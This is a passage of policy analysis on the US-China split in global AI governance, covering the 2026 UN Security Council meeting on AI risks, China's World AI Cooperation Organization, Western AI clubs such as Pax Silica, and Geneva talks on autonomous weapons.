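The Paris summit was the first of these meetings after Trump's return to office. Vice-President JD Vance warned there that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's statement, but the US and Britain refused. The statement barely mentioned severe risks, so neither China's signature nor the American refusal is much evidence of how seriously each country took them.

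A year later the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with only the US and Paraguay against. The panel has no power over any country. Its first report made no policy recommendations because its chairs thought they would politicise the evidence, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The week after the vote, at the India summit, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said the US "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The US still signed the leaders' declaration, as did China and more than 80 other countries. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives, and both it and the summit paid a lot of attention to AI's economic benefits.

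### The Security Council meeting

France called the September 2026 meeting. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Besides Bengio, the speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Zhang's *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot were also expected to speak, but Xinhua's reports of the meeting don't mention them. If the two companies stayed away, the Council lost a chance to question leading developers from both countries together.

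Amodei suggested that governments start with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation and equal attention to development and security. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*), which was not far from the US position.

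The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, although Treasury Secretary Bessent had already proposed the alert system to China. Roytburg takes this as a sign that the administration's public position and its private diplomacy don't fully match. They are easier to reconcile if the administration objects to international authority rather than to dealing with China. A channel between the two governments lets the US decide what to report and gives no third country a say.

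China can support global governance at the UN with little risk because, like the US, it is a permanent member of the Security Council and can veto any resolution that would bind it. Fu's speech is therefore weak evidence that China would accept limits, though it did help China look more responsible than the US.

### China's new organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, when he warned of an emerging AI "monopoly" (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Some reports give 28, which excludes China. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 29, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa. Eight more countries, including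 Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

WAICO is separate from the UN and deals only with civilian AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, went through the agreement article by article. WAICO is meant to train people in member states, match countries that need AI with suppliers, encourage open-source development, and align national rules and technical standards. None of the functions he lists would let it inspect a laboratory or stop a company from releasing a model.

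A council of all WAICO members makes its decisions. It tries for consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 countries ratified the agreement, 26 would have to attend and as few as 18, fewer than half the members, could pass a decision. Magliveras thinks WAICO could in time adopt binding principles and bring them into UN discussions, but it isn't close to doing so. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and China became the first country to ratify it in early November.

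No major Western democracy has signed the WAICO agreement, although any state can apply to join. Magliveras points out that the European Union already has its own AI law, and that WAICO's promoters are mainly interested in Asia, Africa and perhaps Latin America. Western governments probably also have little interest in paying for a Shanghai-based organisation that sets standards by majority vote, since they would start in the minority. US membership would contradict what Kratsios has said about global governance.

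The launch did not visibly damage relations with Washington. Five days after the signing, Reuters reported that the US and China were planning AI talks.

### The clubs that China is not in

The Western institution closest to WAICO's safety work is the international network of AI safety institutes, which began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the US, Britain, Japan, the European Union and Kenya, but not China. Government testers in the network compare methods and run joint tests, for example of how models behave in different languages. In February 2025 China launched its own counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which does not appear to have joined the network.

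The Trump administration has put more effort into selling American AI abroad. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to export complete packages of chips, data centres, models and software. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the order's aim as worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models". So the US does want other countries to follow American AI rules, but it hopes they will adopt them along with the products. In New Delhi, Kratsios urged governments to build "sovereign AI" on American technology, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026).

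A related American initiative, Pax Silica, tries to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths among friendly countries.

| | WAICO | Network of AI safety institutes | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Started** | July 2026 | November 2024 | December 2025 |
| **Members** | 38 countries have signed | Nine countries and the EU at the start | 24 signatories by June 2026 |
| **Main work** | Training, access to technology, standards | Methods for testing advanced models | Supply chains |
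| **Includes the US?** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Includes China?** | Yes | No | No |

Countries can still join groups on both sides. Kenya helped found both WAICO and the network of institutes. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Smaller countries seem to want whatever training, chips and models they can get from either side.

### Influence or exclusion?

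Americans who distrust Chinese-led bodies argue that China uses cheap technology to gain influence. In Paris, Vance told governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes on AI meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". There is some evidence for this view in WAICO, which China proposed and hosts. China also has the most AI to offer WAICO's members, so when the organisation matches a country with a supplier, the supplier will often be Chinese. SESEC, which monitors Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. SESEC leaves open whether members will have a real say or just adopt Chinese standards.

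However, a country can adopt Chinese standards without joining any organization, by building on a Chinese model. Brazil and Indonesia are also large enough to resist rules they dislike, and China has one vote on the council, like every other member. Nobody can judge how much influence China has over WAICO until the organization has made some decisions.

Chinese writers make the opposite charge, that the US is the one excluding others. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese research institute's analysis, which contrasts China's openness with American export controls and "exclusive small-multilateral mechanisms". Xi said in July that AI should not be one country's "solo performance" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). The charge is fair in one respect, since the US could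 apply to join WAICO but China has not been part of the network of institutes or Pax Silica. It is less convincing for other countries, because ten joined Pax Silica at a single summit in June.

The columnist Chen Xia goes further in Asia Times, accusing the US of using its talks with China to push global rules that would put other nations at a permanent disadvantage. That is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's repeated statements to the UN that there should be no global rules. Chen's complaint fits chip controls better, since the US can impose them without anyone's agreement.

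### Safety against access

The US and China disagree about whether safety or access should come first, and so do others. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN's scientific panel found that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. That leaves about 10% for everyone else, which may help explain why many governments worry more about being left out than about losing control of a frontier model.

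China's message at the UN suits these governments. In Geneva, it presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality, while the US argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned the Security Council about safety being used to deny access to technology, which Roytburg reads as a thinly veiled criticism of American chip controls.

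Recent American policy partly supports that warning. Of the five countries that the November 2026 chip rule singles out over smuggling, three (Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia) are founding members of WAICO. The other two have not joined, so the rule doesn't look like a punishment for membership. Access to American models can also be uncertain. Cameron Kerry of Brookings argued in July that the Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models had badly damaged its hopes of exporting American AI.

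Pakistan's argument does not address what to do when a model really is dangerous. If a published model helps with cyberattacks, both engineers and criminals in Karachi can use it. Delangue told the Council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI. His company's experience supports his case for open models for defence, but it is weak evidence about biological weapons, where an attacker may need to succeed only once.

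Governments could ease the dispute by offering access to AI technology in return for safeguards, as the diffusion rule did for some buyers before the US dropped it. Neither the US nor China now offers other countries that bargain. American officials want customers but reject common rules, and the Chinese-led WAICO lists safety among its aims but cannot require it.

### Rules that might bind: autonomous weapons

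An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Governments have discussed rules for these weapons in Geneva for 13 years, under a treaty on conventional weapons to which the US and China both belong. On 21 November 2026, two days after Trump and Xi discussed human control of AI in Shenzhen, the governments in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The US had wanted a five-year process ending in a nonbinding agreement.

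Countries make decisions by consensus under this treaty, so the US or China could have blocked this one, but neither did. Neither risked much by allowing it, since the text may turn out to be voluntary.

The General Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons are less encouraging. In 2023 more than 150 countries supported a nonbinding resolution on the dangers of these weapons. The US voted for it and China abstained. By 2025 negotiations were closer, and the US and Russia voted against a similar nonbinding resolution, this one written with future negotiations in mind. China abstained again.

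Both countries have moved away from even voluntary promises at a separate series of summits on military AI. Both endorsed the first summit's statement, in The Hague in 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, the US endorsed that summit's statement but China didn't. In February 2026, 35 countries signed the statement in A Coruña, Spain, but the US and China both declined.

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, which sometimes makes it sound more willing than the US to restrict these weapons. But its definition covers only weapons that act with no human involvement at any stage, can't be switched off once launched, kill indiscriminately and learn to do things people did not expect. The ban would not cover a drone that finds its own targets but that an operator can recall. China could therefore support a treaty on those terms without giving up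 weapons it is likely to want.

Three days after the Geneva decision, UN Secretary-General António Guterres again called for binding negotiations and said humans must keep control of life-and-death decisions (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed on something similar in Shenzhen. If they did, their diplomats could propose it for the Geneva text.
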